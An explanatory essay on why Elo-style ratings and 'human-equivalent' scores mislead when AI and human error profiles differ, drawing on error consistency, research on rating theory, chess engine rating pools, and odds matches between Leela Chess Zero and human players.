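# Why human-equivalent scores mislead when AI and human error profiles differ

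## What a single score assumes about skill and error

People usually describe how good an AI system is by comparing its score with a human's. If a program and a radiologist each read 90% of a set of X-rays correctly, or a chess program and a strong club player both have a rating of 2000, someone will call the program "human-level".

The label "human-equivalent" can mislead even when the human and AI scores are both accurate, because a score counts errors without recording where they occur. The *error profile* of a person or system is how its errors are distributed across situations, types and degrees of severity. People find many of the same things hard. An AI system with the same score as a person may fail in cases that almost everyone gets right and succeed in cases that people often get wrong. Whether it does better or worse than people then depends on which patients, opponents or tasks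 it encounters.

Three effects get mixed up in discussions of single scores. Equal error counts can come from different errors. The size of a player's advantage can change with the opponent. Results can also form a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These effects require different arithmetic, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Two readers who miss twenty cases each

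Suppose two readers review the same 100 scans and each gets 20 wrong, so both score 80%. They may have gotten the same 20 scans wrong, only a few of the same ones, or none of the same ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure the difference with a number they call *error consistency*. For each case they note only whether each reader was right or wrong, and they count a case as agreement if both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement comes from luck. Two independent readers at 80% will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone produces 68% agreement. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that could exist beyond chance:

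κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors have long used to compare raters, applied here to right and wrong answers.

| Misses in common | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | (1.00 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | (0.68 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 60% | (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25 |

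For two readers who are each right 80% of the time, −0.25 is the lowest possible κ, because they have to agree on at least 60 cases. This is why the value looks mild even though they have no miss in common.

When two readers each score 80% on the same 100 scans, the value of a second opinion depends on how many misses they share. If they share all 20, at least one of them is right on only 80 scans, so the second reader adds nothing. If they share 4, at least one is right on 96. If they share none, at least one is right on all 100, though someone still has to settle the 40 scans on which they disagree.

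Error consistency ignores the kind and severity of errors, so two readers who misread the same scan count as agreeing even if one reports a harmless cyst and the other reports nothing. Geirhos and colleagues add that making the same errors is necessary but not sufficient for two decision-makers to be using the same strategy. A low value is therefore more informative than a high one. They found values close to zero between people and image-recognition networks on some tests.

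### The Elo rating and additivity

Both readers saw the same scans. Chess players don't all face the same opponents, so a chess rating has to correct for who the opponents were. Arpad Elo proposed the standard way of doing this around 1960. Each player gets one number, and if A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. After each game the rating moves by a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a step of 20 points, a favourite who is 200 points ahead gains about 5 for winning and loses about 15 for losing. The rating stops drifting when the player's results match the formula's predictions on average.

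A gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, or odds of 1.78 to 1. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C. The formula multiplies the odds along the chain, so A's odds against C must be 3.16 to 1, an expected score of 76%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so a set of players who behave like this is called *additive*, meaning that the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

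Additivity is a much stronger condition than *transitivity*, which requires only that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Under transitivity, A could score 55% or 99% against C, but the Elo formula fixes the expected score at 76%.

Suppose a machine joins a pool of rated people and scores 50% against those rated 1500 and 15% against those rated 2000. Its rating would be 1500 based on the first result and about 1700 based on the second. Both calculations are correct, but the machine doesn't perform like an ordinary player at either rating. An ordinary 1500 player would score only 5% against the stronger group, and an ordinary 1700 player would score 76% against the weaker one. If the machine divides its games evenly between the two groups, its rating settles near 1555, which predicts too high a score against the weaker group (58%) and too low a score against the stronger one (7%).

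A machine would get these results if it played like someone rated about 1820 but committed a *blunder* in 42% of its games. A blunder here is a single error that is large enough to change the result and that any of these opponents can punish. The machine would then score 50% against the 1500-rated players and 15% against the 2000-rated players. The blunders help the 2000-rated players little, because they would have won most of those games anyway, but they give the 1500-rated players wins they would rarely have had otherwise. This error profile, which few people share, makes the machine's rating depend on which opponents it plays.

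### A winner who earns less

Poker players measure their results in money, usually in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where a big blind is a fixed forced bet. In an invented example, a machine M wins 5 bb/100 from a good human player H. H wins 60 bb/100 from a weak player W, but M wins only 30 bb/100 from W.

| | against M | against H | against W | average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | – | +5 | +30 | +17.5 |
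| H | −5 | – | +60 | +27.5 |
| W | −30 | −60 | – | −45 |

M beats both H and W, but H has the higher average winnings, by 10 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). M wins 5 bb/100 from H, and H wins 60 from W. If margins were additive, M would win 65 from W, but it wins only 30.

One possible cause of such a table is *adaptivity*, which means changing one's play in response to what a particular opponent reveals. H notices that W folds too often, so H bluffs W heavily. M plays the same sound game against everybody and misses most of the money H wins this way.

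Whether M or H ranks higher depends on whom they play, even if no one's skill changes. M comes out ahead if they play only each other, but H earns more if each of them plays more than a quarter of its hands against W.

This trio is still transitive, because M beats both H and W, and H beats W. The list M, H, W is therefore correct about who beats whom and misleading only about the margins. If W instead won 30 from M, the results would form a cycle and no list would be correct. Such cycles arise in Go when amateurs defeat a program that defeats professionals. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a perfectly balanced cycle, Elo gives every player the same rating and predicts a score of 50% for every pairing.

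### Equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cycle, and it also shows what it can mean to play a game perfectly. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who picks among the three options at random with equal probability averages zero against every opponent. This is an *equilibrium strategy*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat such a strategy on average.

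A strategy's *exploitability* is the amount the best possible counter-strategy would win against it, beyond the value of the game (zero in rock-paper-scissors, since the game treats both sides alike). Someone who always plays rock loses 1 point per game to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 1. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 per game to constant paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter. Choosing randomly among the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

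But the one-third mix wins nothing from the person who always plays rock. To win that money, a player has to switch to paper, and a player who always plays paper loses 1 per game to scissors. So an unbeatable strategy can profit little from weak opponents, and the strategy that profits most from them may be easy to beat. In more complex games, many mistakes cost money even against an equilibrium strategy, which is why M can win 30 from W without adapting. There is still a tradeoff between safety and profit in these games, and a single average doesn't show it.

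### When ratings reverse the order

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games that resembles the poker trio but uses win probabilities. Player 1 narrowly beats both others, while player 2 beats player 3 easily. For example, if player 1 scores 55% against each opponent, player 2 scores 95% against player 3, and everyone plays everyone equally often, player 1 collects 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points per round and player 2 collects 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. The fitted Elo ratings then put player 2 about 77 points *above* player 1, and so predict that player 1 will score 39% against player 2, when the true figure is 55%. With player 1 still scoring 55% against each opponent, Elo ranks player 2 above player 1 whenever player 2 scores more than 65% against player 3.

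Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The probability that i beats j is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_i v_j (u_i − u_j)))

If both consistencies are positive, the player with the greater strength is the favourite, and a larger product of the consistencies makes that player a heavier favourite. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Low consistency moves a player's chance of winning towards 50% against any opponent. When all consistencies equal 1, the formula reduces to Elo's on a different scale. For the three players above, strengths of 2.0, 1.2 and 0 with consistencies of 0.1, 2.5 and 1 reproduce all three results and rank player 1 highest.

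The same method gives the chess machine a rating of 1500 and a consistency of about 0.6, if the human players have a consistency of 1. These values fit both of its measured results and imply that it would score 85% against people rated 1000. The machine that blunders in 42% of its games would score only about 58% against them, provided they too can punish the blunders. Two quite different players can therefore match on both measured results and still score differently against other opponents. Reporting consistency alongside the rating helps, but the two numbers are still far from an error profile.

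It doesn't always correct the ranking either. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) constructs transitive games in which the main transitive part of this kind of rating still gets the order wrong. It also proves that plain Elo gets the order right if one first compresses the results so that big wins count for little more than small ones, fits the ratings, and then reverses the compression. Compression helps because Elo misorders players in transitive games when the largest margins are much larger than the smallest, which lets a player make up for losing to the best players by beating the worst by wide margins.

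How much routing goes on depends on the schedule, and Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general result about that. Whenever head-to-head results are not additive, there are at least two ways of pairing the same players that lead to different long-run Elo ratings. No cycle is needed. (By "intransitivity" they mean any failure of additivity, which is a wider use of the word than the one here.)

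One of the paper's examples shows how the proof works. Three players play rock-paper-scissors but never choose paper, and a coin flip decides ties. Player 1 picks rock 90% of the time, player 2 50% and player 3 10%. Because rock beats scissors, playing more rock is better. Player 1 beats player 2 with probability 70%, player 2 beats player 3 with probability 70%, and player 1 beats player 3 with probability 90%. The ranking is clear, but two steps of 70% should combine to give player 1 an 84% chance of beating player 3, not 90%.

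Suppose first that players 1 and 3 never meet. A score of 70% corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so player 1 ends up 147 points above player 2 and 294 above player 3. Now suppose instead that players 1 and 2 never meet, and each plays only player 3. The 90% score puts player 1 about 382 points above player 3, and player 2 is still 147 above player 3. The gap between players 1 and 2 has grown from 147 points to 235, although nobody's skill or play has changed. The ratings add up the gaps along whatever chain of games connects two players, and without additivity different chains give different sums. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed pattern of pairings that connects everyone, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. So ratings can look settled and still depend partly on who plays whom.

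Near-duplicates in the pool similarly distort ratings. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each player, fitted Elo ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to 63%, although the true figure is still 90%, because the many close games against B outweigh the one lopsided pairing. Testing a dozen slightly different versions of one program against each other creates this kind of pool.

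### Skill among people alone

If human players already broke these assumptions badly, a machine that broke them would not be unusual. The evidence on whether humans do is extensive but somewhat confusing, partly because researchers test different assumptions under similar names.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers the best-known picture, a spinning top standing on its point. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of cycles among strategies of about that skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. If this picture is right, a ranking works well for comparing a beginner with a master but badly for comparing two middling players with different styles.

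Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on strategies that algorithms had produced, for instance by letting a search program look more or fewer moves ahead, and people's strategies may differ. One referee also questioned the shape itself in the reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. If the winners came from a table of random results, most strategies would still beat about half of the others, and few would beat nearly all or nearly none, so the same bulge might appear. The referee liked the work but still wanted to see the test on random games after Czarnecki and colleagues replied.

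In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human players using over a billion games from the online chess servers Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, calculated each band's average result against every other band, and counted the cycles of three that pass through each band. They also sorted the bands into layers by repeatedly solving for an equilibrium strategy and removing the bands it used. Wide layers indicate many cycles. Both methods produced a spinning-top shape, widest at ratings of 1300 to 1700, in every year they studied. Most players are also rated in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles help to keep them there, because a player at that level has to learn to meet many different counter-strategies before moving up.

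I̶t is a striking result, but a billion games make it sound firmer than it is.

Sanjaya and colleagues treat rating bands as the players, so individual styles average out before any cycles are counted. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, or about 1.4 million a year. One band counts as beating another if its average result against it is above zero by any amount, and neighbouring bands score so close to even that luck can decide the sign. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with the Elo formula's prediction, which can never form a cycle. These gaps are most common where there are few players, so the method could account for some of the match between the bulge in cycles and the ratings where most players are found. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a Chinese chess program, reports the same bulge at middling strength in over 10,000 human games,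 but it also sorts players into bins, so it shares much of the weakness.

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games between players rated at least 2400 and players rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, every player's consistency was positive, which in their scheme means that the game is transitive. Tournament results from the video game StarCraft II looked less clearly transitive, even for pairs with over 200 games. The chess finding is consistent with cycles becoming rarer near the highest skill levels. But the sample contains no middling players, so the finding is equally consistent with human chess having hardly any cycles at any level.

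*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) reports that in its best predictive model for StarCraft II, more than 70% of player triplets violate "stochastic transitivity". This finding and that of Bertrand and colleagues can both be right, because the condition is strict enough that a triplet can violate it without forming a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A triplet violates it if player k is better than player j head to head, yet some third player i does at least as well against k as against j. The poker trio would count, since M beats H but W loses less to M than to H. Most of the 70% could be triplets like this, where the margins depend on the opponent but there is no cycle.

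*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports the broadest test, covering eight sets of real results, including chess games by 185,000 players and Go games by 426,000. Tang and colleagues fitted ratings to one part of the data, then tested whether adding them to ratings fitted to the rest improved predictions for the rest. If each player had one fixed strength and strengths were additive, the earlier ratings would not improve the predictions. They did in all eight cases, and for chess the probability of that happening by chance was below one in ten billion. Changes in players' skills over time, which Tang and colleagues also found, may explain part of this result. With this much data, a test will also detect deviations too small to matter in practice.

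Departures from what a single score predicts often seem to be small, or at least hard to use. When Tang and colleagues compared how well several systems predict the next game, Elo and its close relatives did better than richer models in six of the eight datasets, including chess, Go and tennis. A model that learns a separate win rate for every pair of the 185,000 chess players has to learn about 17 billion rates. With only about 125 games per player, it has too little data to do this, and a cruder model that needs less data predicts better. The richer models did better in the card game Hearthstone, where the dataset has only 27 competitors with thousands of games each.

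One number predicts games among people fairly well, though their results are not strictly additive. Tang and colleagues warn that it can produce inconsistent rankings under arbitrary pairings, even when the players are transitive. A single rating is less reliable still for a machine whose blunders are unlike any other player's, because the games used to set the human ratings contain no information about how such a player does against each kind of opponent.

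## Chess engines rated against people and against each other

Chess engines get most of their ratings from games against one another. Stockfish, long one of the strongest engines, has about 3600 points for rapid games on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate only engines. Magnus Carlsen has about 2800 on the list of the International Chess Federation (FIDE), which rates people by their tournament games. Under the Elo formula, an 800-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of 1%. He might well do that badly, but we can't conclude that from these ratings, because they come from different *player pools*, the sets of opponents whose games produced each rating.

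The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on CCRL's list would not change the results it predicts. Lichess tells its users that ratings only compare players within the same pool. Even two lists from one organisation may not share a scale. In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) asked the computer-chess forum TalkChess why Stockfish has almost 3800 points on CCRL's blitz list and 3600 on its rapid list. John Kominek, who runs large engine experiments as a hobby, replied that these are two unconnected pools.

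Putting engine and human ratings on the same scale requires games between engines and people. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began its engine rating list in 1984 and used tournament games against Swedish players to set the level. It lowered the whole list several times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total. From 1991, the association based the level on 337 games that engines had played against Swedes between 1987 and 1991. In August 2000, it compared the list with newer games against people and lowered it by another 100 points.

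Every correction lowered the ratings. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, quotes the explanations that the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, considered in 2000: Swedish and international ratings might differ, people might have learned to play against engines, or a list built from engine games might have a "spreading effect". Karlsson didn't know which was right. If the list was merely too high, subtracting the same amount from every rating would fix it, but if it spread players too far apart, it would become wrong again as soon as the engines improved.

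### Do engine-only games stretch the gaps?

Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, thought that engines' rating gains against each other were larger than their gains against people. He used *performance ratings*, where a performance rating is the rating that would best explain a player's results in one event or period. Against people, the top programs had a performance rating of 2444 in 1995–1997 and 2647 in 1998–2000, but gained only 62 more points in 2001–2003. On the Swedish list, which rates programs mainly on games against each other, the best programs of late 2003 were rated about 200 points higher than the best of three years earlier.

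Sonas's explanation starts with search depth. An engine that looks 17 moves ahead finds everything that one looking 15 moves ahead finds, plus a little more, which can be enough to win game after game. People don't look nearly that far ahead, so the extra two moves matter less against them. Programmers could also buy the older engines and search their stored openings for weaknesses, which helped the new engines much more against the old ones than against people.

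The gap also depended on which people played. In an earlier column, *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003), Sonas reported that the strongest programs scored worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them, and better than expected against people rated above 2600. For example, the engine Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. Its opponents' average rating was 2445 in one and 2325 in the other, so the same score gave performance ratings of 2740 and 2620. Ten games per tournament is too few to show much, but the wider pattern is in the same direction as in the example of the invented machine, whose rating rose with the strength of its opponents.

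Members of TalkChess have tried to estimate how much CCRL stretches rating differences compared with human ratings. In the 2019 thread *CCRL scaling versus human player*, a programmer posting as xr_a_y asked how to convert CCRL ratings to human ones. Kai Laskos suggested that the scales meet at 2800 and that every 100 points below this on CCRL are worth 70 against people, so a CCRL rating of 2300 would mean about 2450 in human tournaments. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, thought 85 points more accurate for CCRL's slower games, because CCRL's statistical method already pulls ratings together. He also thought CCRL ratings were low by human standards, and expected an engine rated 2700 on CCRL to exceed 2800 against people. On his figures, the two scales would meet only well above 2800. Another member offered a counterexample, an old chess computer rated about 1575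 on CCRL and 2075 on a list closer to human ratings. In his view, the two lists agree near 700 and then diverge, which would make CCRL the narrower scale among weak engines.

The statistical method alone can change ratings this much. In another thread, *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman noted that CCRL's ratings for engines at strong-amateur level are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than those of CEGT, another engine-only list.

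Newer data come from Computer Chess Index (2026), a project that rates engines in controlled matches and also runs some of them as bots on Lichess. Its first approximation for 13 bots is

Lichess rating ≈ engine rating / 1.8225 + 987

so 100 points in the engine pool correspond to only 55 on Lichess. The project lists this formula with warnings and hasn't adopted it, and its own data show why. The engine Sykora is 91 points below the engine Anodos in the project's fastest games but 210 points above it in the same kind of games on Lichess. No formula that only stretches or shifts a scale can change the order of two players.

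Lichess ratings aren't a purely human standard either. The programmer xr_a_y complained that most challenges to his bot there came from other engines. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, collected moves by Lichess players rated above 3000 and found that 76% to 98% of the raw data came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules.

Ratings can also mislead in this way when no people are involved. In De Billoëz's thread, Kominek described limiting how many positions each version of Stockfish could examine per move. Up to about 260,000 positions, all versions of similar strength played each other. Above that, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller limits. Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 points, while the newer versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600 because they could always draw some of their games. Version 10 was also rated above version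 11. But when the two played each other at the largest limit, version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50.

Games between engines probably exaggerate the rating gaps that appear when engines play people, at least among strong engines. The size of the exaggeration is unclear. Estimates run from 15% to 45%, the best direct evidence is over twenty years old, and few people now play serious games against engines without a handicap.

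There are two substitutes for such games. In his own *Humanized Engine Rating List*, lkaufman (2021) rates engines by 200-game matches against a large neural network slowed to about ten positions a second, which he considers a good stand-in for a top human player. The other approach is to grade the moves themselves. In seminar notes, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, 2025) reports that both the share of moves matching an engine's first choice and the average size of errors change roughly in a straight line with human ratings, so a rating can be estimated from anyone's moves. He says this works up to about 3100, roughly the strength of the analysis used for the grading. One of the lines puts flawless play at 3193, far below the ratings of today's best engines on engine lists.

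Grading by average error also leaves out where the errors fall, so it can give the same grade to two players who are not equally hard to beat.

### Where people and engines go wrong

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compared 10,317 games from human tournaments with games between engines at similarly slow time limits. Engines value a position in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. A move's error is the value it loses compared with the engine's preferred move.

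In human games, the average error grows steeply as the position becomes lopsided, whichever side is ahead. In engine games it grows about half as fast, and it hardly grows at all for an engine that is ahead. People also score 2 to 3 percentage points less from a position of a given value when it is their turn to move, even though the value already accounts for whose turn it is. Regan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. People make large mistakes at a rate close to 4%, which is about enough to explain the difference, and the difference is absent in engine games.

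Many of the extra errors in lopsided positions have little effect on the expected score. By the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to human results, a one-pawn error lowers a player's expected score by about 18 percentage points in a level position, but by only about 5 when the player is four pawns ahead. The researchers used games between players at least 150 rating points apart to test whether people sensibly take more risks when less is at stake. Such a rating gap shifts the evaluation at which both players have equal chances by up to a pawn. If players were weighing risks, the evaluation at which they err least should shift too, but it stayed at zero. Regan and colleagues concluded that people judge a difference between two moves relative to the whole imbalance, much as a shopper ignores five dollars on the price of a car. They also found that players who face a higher-rated opponent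 make notably larger errors when they are ahead.

These engines were rated around 3000 and the people mostly between 2300 and 2800, so strength could explain part of the contrast. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the human curve was about equally steep for strong and weak players, and Regan and colleagues cite earlier work by Guid and Bratko in which engines made fewer blunders than people even after an adjustment for strength. However, engines also did the grading, which may have favored the sort of moves that engines play.

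### Programs that imitate human players

If engines differ from people in kind, and not only in strength, then weakening an engine shouldn't make it play like a person. Programmers usually weaken engines by limiting the search, switching off parts of the evaluation, or having the program sometimes play a move other than its best. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that weakened engines were poor at predicting the moves of ordinary Lichess players. They built Maia as an alternative, a set of neural networks each trained on the games of people in one rating range to predict the move a person would play rather than the best move.

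Later versions put all levels into a single network. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 takes as input the position and one of 11 rating categories for each player. A researcher can therefore change only the category and see how the predicted mistake changes. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared the generations on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the human moves, Maia-2 52.0%, and the new Maia-3 57.1%.

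Position and rating don't determine which move a person will play. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicted 47.61% of moves from the position alone and 55.23% when it also had the clock and the earlier moves. Nobody should expect a model to reach 100%, because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same amateur doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

Maia-3 is least reliable for the very best players. Carlson gave it Stockfish's evaluations of its 16 most likely moves and measured how much its predictions improved. A standard measure of prediction error fell by about 0.5% for people rated 2500 to 2600 and by 22% for people above 3000. The improvement was largest where Maia-3's top predicted move had a tactical flaw that the human player had avoided. Maia-3 therefore seems to capture which moves players at a given level find natural, but to miss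 the concrete calculation that the strongest people use to check those moves. The top group included only 105 verified people, though the predictions improved for most of them individually.

### Language models rated through Stockfish

Researchers now rate language models at chess by playing them against weakened engines. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models that were leading in February 2026 play 40 games per pairing, then fitted Elo-style ratings with the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, set to zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 points, and OpenAI's o3 came third with 1009. Gemini's score measures only its distance from DeepSeek V3.2, so it isn't equivalent to the 1325 rating of an ordinary human club player.

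Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also played the models against several Stockfish skill levels and used those levels' CCRL ratings as an external scale. They warn that the resulting estimates are less reliable outside the range of levels used. Even within that range, the estimates only compare the models with other engines, and a claim about human strength would also require a doubtful conversion from CCRL to FIDE ratings.

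The models also lose games by failing to name a legal move, which neither club players nor Stockfish do. They receive no list of legal moves and lose the game if they fail to name one in four attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five retries to finish a game, and often more than ten. Only 10% to 20% of those retries came early in the game. A common failure was to leave the king in check. An opponent who merely prolongs the game therefore has a chance of winning that a rating from Stockfish matches would not show.

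### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

People could once compete with chess engines by exploiting the engines' peculiar errors. In October 2002 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match with the engine Deep Fritz in Bahrain, with two wins each and four draws. Engines of that period searched possible moves to a certain depth, then evaluated the final positions with hand-written rules, such as counting the pieces. A danger beyond that depth did not affect the engine's choice of move.

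Kramnik won games 2 and 3 with quiet play, collecting small, lasting advantages that would matter only further ahead than the engine could search. He lost game 5 through a blunder. In game 6 he gave up a piece to attack, which led to the short-range calculation that engines do best. Fritz defended, and Kramnik resigned in a position that later analysis judged to be a draw. The 4–4 score therefore came from two players who failed in nearly opposite situations. Kramnik also had help. The programmers had frozen the engine's code, he had practised against a copy for months, and he could adjourn long games overnight and analyse them with that copy.

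A year later, in *Man vs Machine*, a column on the chess site ChessBase, Sonas (2003) counted seven drawn matches in a row between top engines and people rated 2700 or more. He doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the best humans, but he was soon proved wrong when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006. *Humans are no match* (Lyman, 2008) treats that match as settling the question. According to Kaufman, Kramnik had even more help this time, since he could look at the engine's stored openings during the games.

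Anti-computer play no longer saves people from losing to engines in normal chess, because engines now search much deeper and neural networks evaluate slow, lasting advantages far better than the old rules did. Copeland notes in *Man vs Machine Historical Archive* that all matches between people and top engines are now played at some form of odds.

### Knight odds and the contempt setting

In an odds game, one side starts without a specified piece. People can still win at these handicaps, and engines of the same era get very different results.

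Komodo, for years one of the strongest engines, lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon in a 2020 match in which it started each game without a knight, a handicap called knight odds. Its successor, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three later knight-odds matches against grandmasters, a score of 33%. In 2024 a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network, played 18 knight-odds games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, a score of 83%, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, a post on the project's own site (Marcogio9, 2024).

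The difference between 33% and 83% would be worth 400 rating points if the opponents and conditions had been equal. They weren't quite equal, because the Lenderman match was unofficial, played on Lichess against a single grandmaster, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Normal engine play works badly when the engine gives odds, because its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. When the engine starts without a knight, nearly every line looks lost, so it picks the one that loses least. That line often simplifies the position, which is what the human player wants. ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* describes how Petr Neuman, rated 2468, found a way to win in 2015. He built a solid pawn structure, forced exchanges of pieces, and won three games in a row from the resulting endgames.

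The *contempt* setting changes the assumption about the opponent. In Leela, it is a simulated rating advantage. At a contempt of 450, the value the project published in early 2024, the engine evaluates its winning and drawing chances as though it were rated 450 points above its opponent. It then favours positions in which a weaker player is likely to make a mistake, even if a perfect player would not.

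An invented example shows how a move that is worse against engines can score better against people. Suppose Leela can play a safe move, which exchanges queens and leaves it an expected score of 15% whatever the opponent does, or a tricky one. If the opponent finds the refutation of the tricky move, Leela's expected score drops to 5%; otherwise it rises to 50%. Against another engine, which always finds the refutation, the tricky move is worse. Against people who find it 40% of the time, the tricky move yields 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%, more than twice the safe move's score. It is the better choice as long as opponents find the refutation less than about 78% of the time.

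A deeper search can even make an engine play worse if the assumption is wrong. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that graphs the bot's online games, recalled that a Leela network without contempt did worse once it examined more than about 1000 positions, because the extra search refuted its best ideas. The commenter was not certain of this.

The Lenderman network's developers also trained it on knight-odds games between the earlier Leela, with contempt, and an engine that imitated strong human play. Contempt encodes only that the opponent is weaker, whereas games against the imitation also contain information about which positions people handle badly. Regan and colleagues' findings suggest that such positions are common in odds games, because the person starts several pawns ahead against a much stronger opponent, and human errors grow in both conditions.

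The matches above support the claim that two engines that are close in normal games can be hundreds of points apart at odds, if the developers have prepared only one of them for human opponents. Those matches involved Komodo, so it is an extrapolation to say that Stockfish is weaker than Leela at odds. Stockfish's lead over Leela in normal games, which held for years, is now less certain. Monroe and colleagues call Stockfish the engine generally considered strongest, with Leela often a close runner-up, but they also report that their new network design added over 100 points to Leela and brought it tournament victories over Stockfish.

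An odds bot has no single human rating either, because extra thinking time helps the person much more than the bot. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the knight-odds bot of the time at about 2630 on FIDE's scale in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In games of about a minute per player, the bot had won 178 and drawn 2 against opponents whose Lichess ratings averaged 2560.

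### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The most careful test so far took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela's odds bots over the internet. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* is the Leela Chess Zero project's own account of the event. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed from two home computers, one of which handled up to 12 games at once. Prize money for wins and draws kept the players serious, and the setting ruled out cheating.

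Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds, with Leela playing White without its queenside rook. The players' ratings in these games ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. Nine held titles, from national master to international master. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Rook-odds games | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Performance rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
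| All players | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Other players | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | about 2210 |

A performance rating of 2321 without a rook is above the 2300 that FIDE requires for its FIDE Master title. The project also checked how accurately the people had played, using Lichess's percentage measure. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Leela typically kept the position complicated and gradually reduced the deficit until one serious error made the game close. The five people who won simplified into winning endgames, as Neuman had done ten years earlier.

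By this measure, Leela did better against the stronger players. The project says this is normal for its odds bots because they play as though the opponent were good enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes well for the person, the bot therefore often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

That may be true over many thousands of online games, but the Jerusalem results don't show it. The titled players drew 5 of their 17 games (29%), and the weaker, untitled players drew 3 of 14 (21%). Another explanation is that the untitled players were stronger than their ratings. Of the 17 people who played at rook odds, 12 were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. If the untitled juniors were 100 or 200 points stronger than listed, most of the difference between the two groups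 disappears.

Chance might also explain the gap of about 210 points between the groups, which is less than twice its standard error. With 31 games, the overall figure of 2321 has a 95% margin of more than 100 points on either side. Most people played two games, so the results aren't fully independent and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

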